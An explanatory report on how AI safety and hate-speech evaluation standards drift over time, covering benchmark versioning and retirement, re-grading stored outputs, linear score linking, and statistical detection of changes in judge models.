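*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models, most of them now old, as hate speech detectors. It ranked them on four fixed benchmarks and on two tests designed to reflect changes in language. One test used Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, taken from a Singaporean dataset. The other used 341 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, where one sentence in each pair contained a recent coinage such as "doomscrolling".

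Models' ranks on one fixed benchmark correlated modestly with their ranks on another, at 0.36 on average. The correlations between the fixed benchmarks and the dated posts ranged from −0.28 to −0.15. Their 90 percent confidence intervals all include zero, so there is no good evidence that models with high scores on fixed benchmarks do worse on the posts. But the intervals all lie below 0.36, which suggests that the fixed benchmarks correlate less with the posts than with one another. For the new words, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, with intervals too wide to support much of a conclusion.

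The difference may not be entirely due to time, since the posts also come from a particular place. The scores for each year are even harder to interpret, because hateful posts became rarer in the sample. One small model apparently labelled every post harmless, and its scores imply that the hateful share fell from about 50 to 29 percent. F1 usually falls when the category becomes rarer, even if the detector makes errors at the same rates. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. With its 2017 error rates, it would have scored about 0.64 on the 2022 posts, so most of the decline comes from the mix of posts rather than from changes in language.

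The paired sentences are clearer evidence that models can misread new words. Although the sentences in each pair had the same meaning, GPT-4o changed its verdict on 9.4 percent of the pairs, and six other models changed theirs on more than 11 percent. A judge model could make the same mistake, and then new prompts alone would not bring a suite up to date.

### When a standard goes out of date without a signal

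Developers of capability suites can usually tell when they need a new test, because scores get so close to the maximum that further gains show little. San Joaquin and colleagues call this saturation and cite two examples, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and the programming tasks in HumanEval. Three of the five developers Li and colleagues interviewed called it a common reason for retiring a benchmark.

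Scores on a safety suite are more ambiguous. If the typical unsafe rate falls from 12 percent to 1 percent, models may have become safer, but they may also have learned the published prompts, or users may now be asking for other harmful things. A suite's users would probably notice a judge that labels nearly everything unsafe, but they would have more trouble noticing an outdated standard that still gives believable scores. If most people came to think that a disclaimer should not excuse bad financial advice, AILuminate would still pass that advice, and its unsafe rates would not change.

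The owners of a suite can check whether the standard has changed by asking new raters each year to label a sample of old responses without seeing the old labels. They also need to know how much raters disagree when the standard hasn't changed. If two panels from the same year disagree on 8 percent of the responses, and this year's panel disagrees with the old labels on 10 percent, there is little reason to suspect a change. Disagreement on 20 percent would be worth investigating, especially if most of it concerned one topic.

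### Versions, expiry dates and retirement

Software developers use version numbers to show which changes matter, and evaluators have begun to do the same. *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, a guide from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a label with a number and a letter. The number changes when the scoring, dataset, prompts or time limits change, since any of these can affect results. The letter changes when only the way of running the test changes. Scores from versions 3-A and 3-B are therefore comparable, but scores from 3-A and 4-A may not be. For example, GPT-5 might score higher than GPT-4o partly because it was tested on a newer version that allows more time.

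An expiry date forces a suite's owners to decide whether to revise it, even if nothing in the scores suggests a problem, whereas a version number only records a revision they have already decided to make. If the date is too early, the owners lose a useful series of comparable results, and if it is too late, it does little good.

San Joaquin and colleagues propose a fuller procedure for retiring benchmarks. They list seven reasons to retire one, including saturation, leaked data, wrong labels and changes in the meaning of words or tasks. The owners would assess the problem, publish a report on which results remain valid, and then notify users. Many faults justify retiring only part of a benchmark. In MMLU, a large set of exam questions, other researchers found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions they analysed but estimated that 6.49 percent of the whole set had errors. The owners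 could remove or correct the virology questions and keep most of the test.

If a benchmark's developers have moved on, someone else may have to retire it. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that bodies such as the European Union's AI Office could publish lists of retired benchmarks and let developers appeal. They set no thresholds and compare their criteria to case law, which is refined through experience. This flexibility is reasonable because benchmarks differ so much, but it leaves the owners of a safety suite without a rule for how many verdicts must look wrong before they retire it.

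Publishing a new rubric doesn't guarantee that a judge will apply it either. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical questions, in which a small language model reversed the grading criteria. The judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but it did so for only 16.8 percent of responses from Gemma and 32.2 percent of those from Llama. The small model may have made some mistakes in reversing the criteria, though the researchers checked a sample by hand. Anyone who revises a suite should therefore check whether the verdicts have changed where they were supposed to.

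### Re-grading stored outputs

When a scorer changes, the simplest way to keep results comparable is to regrade the old outputs. Suppose model A has an unsafe rate of 25 percent on a suite of 1,000 prompts. The owners then revise the standard, and a newer model, B, gets 18 percent under the new standard. The developer announces an improvement of seven percentage points.

The owners still have model A's responses, so they regrade them under the new standard. Of the 250 responses graded unsafe under the old standard, 150 are still unsafe, and 20 that used to pass now fail. Model A's new unsafe rate is (150 + 20) ÷ 1,000, or 17 percent.

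| Model | Old standard | New standard |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 17% |
| B | – | 18% |

The apparent improvement the developer announced came entirely from the new standard, which lowered the figure by eight points (25 to 17). The change of model raised it by one point (17 to 18). With 1,000 responses from each model, the standard error of that one-point difference is about 1.7 points, so there is no good evidence that B is less safe than A, or safer.

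Grading B's responses under the old standard would also be useful. If B's rate were 20 percent under that standard, B would be safer than A by the old standard and about equal by the new one. Readers could then see that the comparison depends on which standard they accept.

Re-grading takes little work, but it requires the responses themselves, and public databases often hold only scores. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a project that collects more than 22,000 model results on 2,200 benchmarks in a common format, which makes comparable scores easier to find. But evaluators can't tell from a score alone how many of the responses behind it would pass under a revised standard.

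Stored responses also don't help when the prompts change, because model A never answered the new ones. The owners would have to run A again, which may be impossible if its developer has withdrawn it. They can avoid this by keeping some of the old prompts in the new version and comparing the models on those.

### Linking an old scale to a new one

Sometimes the owners can re-grade only a sample of the old responses. If the suite uses a numerical scale, they can use this sample to convert the other scores. Testing organisations call this linking, and the responses that receive grades on both scales are the common items. The linear formula is

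new score = mean on new scale + (SD on new scale ÷ SD on old scale) × (old score − mean on old scale)

where the means and standard deviations (SD) come from the common items. Suppose 200 common responses have a mean harm score of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 1.0 under the old standard, and 3.2 and 1.2 under the new one. An old score of 4 then corresponds to 3.2 + 1.2 × (4 − 2.8), or 4.64. If the owners keep 4 as the threshold for "unsafe", they have made the suite stricter, because a new score of 4 corresponds to an old score of only about 3.5.

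The formula gives every response with the same old score the same new score. This works if the new raters are just harsher or use more of the scale, but not if the revision changes what they are grading. Suppose raters using the old version of a suite checked financial advice for a disclaimer, and raters using the new version grade the quality of the advice. Foolish advice with a disclaimer will score lower than before and sound advice without one will score higher, so no single line can convert the scores. The suite's owners could detect this problem from a low correlation between the old and new grades on the common items.

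Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, corrected for changes in people's standards by including the same item in two rounds of rating. They asked 63 scientists to rate research ideas written by an AI system from 0 to 10, then adjusted the system to choose ideas more like those the scientists had preferred. The scientists rated the new selection in a second round, typically about three weeks later. In both rounds they also rated the same human-written idea, without knowing that it would be repeated.

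The scientists scored the AI's ideas 0.29 points higher in the second round, but they also scored the unchanged idea 0.44 points higher. After the researchers subtracted each scientist's change on the unchanged idea, the difference was −0.16, so the scores no longer showed an improvement.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that human standards had drifted, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the averages. The rise of 0.44 was not statistically significant, and the interval for the corrected difference runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which is consistent with a real improvement of 0.29. Individual scientists were also inconsistent in their ratings. The researchers calculate that one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points to exceed measurement error. Because each person rated only one common item, much of this error enters the correction. The researchers suggest using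 several common items, which would be practical in a safety suite because responses are shorter than research proposals.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed chatbot

Standards can also change without the evaluators deciding to change them. Many judge models run on a company's servers, and the company can update them without notice. If a chatbot's scores then get worse, its developer can't tell whether the chatbot or the judge has changed.

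Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, solves this with a fixed set of responses that people have already graded. The current judge regularly regrades one of them, mixed in with its ordinary work. Changes in the chatbot can't affect these responses or their human grades, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human grades grows or shrinks, the judge must have changed.

Some differences will arise by chance, and checking for them every day would eventually produce a false alarm. Li handles this with a running bet that the judge has changed. For one criterion, and for a judge that may have become harsher, the stake starts at 1, and each re-graded response multiplies it by

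1 + λ × (usual gap − current gap)

The gap is the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen using only past results. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the stake has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks. Suppose λ is 1 and the usual gap is 0.5, meaning the judge and the people agree on average. If the judge becomes harsher by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap falls to 0.4, the multiplier becomes about 1.1, and the stake passes 20 after 32 re-graded responses.

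In Li's tests, this method detected a switch of the judge from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the system under test. When the judge's prompt was made stricter, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 240 on another. Repeated use of a standard statistical test raised a false alarm in 75 percent of runs in which nothing had changed. These were clear changes to the judge, and gradual ones would presumably take longer to detect.

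### What the common items preserve

Shared items can keep scores comparable only if the items stay the same, but keeping them the same can also preserve old mistakes. Suppose the fixed set includes a story that raters approved before anyone noticed that it explains how to disable an alarm. A new judge that correctly fails the story will seem to have drifted, and the developer may then adjust the judge to match the old, mistaken label.

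Dropping every item whose verdict changes would also be a mistake. Those items are where the old and new standards differ, so without them a major revision would look minor. The owners should instead keep the old label and add the new one with a date and a reason. The earlier decision then no longer governs new cases, like a precedent that a court has overruled, but evaluators can still use it to compare results across versions.

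The common items also don't have to count toward the current score. An owner could set aside 200 old responses to check whether the scorer has changed, and choose all new prompts for scoring. The old responses would connect the versions without limiting the new one to harms that its designers knew about years earlier. These responses would have to stay private, because a developer who knew them could train a judge to reproduce their labels.

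### Revisions at MLCommons and NIST

MLCommons has revised AILuminate several times. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reported that version 1.1 added French. In 2026, MLCommons introduced a system for regularly refreshing the prompts. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) calls for measures of the quality and coverage of new prompts, a wider range of contributors, and records that others can audit. With a regular schedule, MLCommons doesn't have to wait for a sign that the suite is out of date before revising it.

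These changes affect the languages and the prompts, but the definition of "unsafe" can stay the same when the prompts change. It also stays the same when AILuminate's reference system improves and its grades become harder to earn. Ghosh and colleagues also list possible changes to the grading, including a graded scale in place of pass or fail, clearer guidelines for raters, and a more transparent way to improve unclear policies. They acknowledge that the written standard follows US cultural norms and that the public had no chance to comment on it. A public consultation might reveal disagreements that scores would not, such as over whether a disclaimer should be enough to make financial advice acceptable.

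Government guidance on evaluation is also at an early stage. NIST released AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, as an initial public draft in 2026, so a documented revision would normally come with the next version. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) already refers readers to the draft for tests of AI agents. Li and colleagues want NIST and similar bodies to collect information on who uses which benchmarks and pass it on to the benchmarks' developers. This would address the lack of feedback that discouraged one of their interviewees.

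The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* asks evaluators to keep versions of their code and to record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods. With these records, a later evaluator could check whether two scores came from the same standard. The guidance doesn't cover how to build new evaluations or interpret their results, so a suite's owners will need other advice on when to change its standard.
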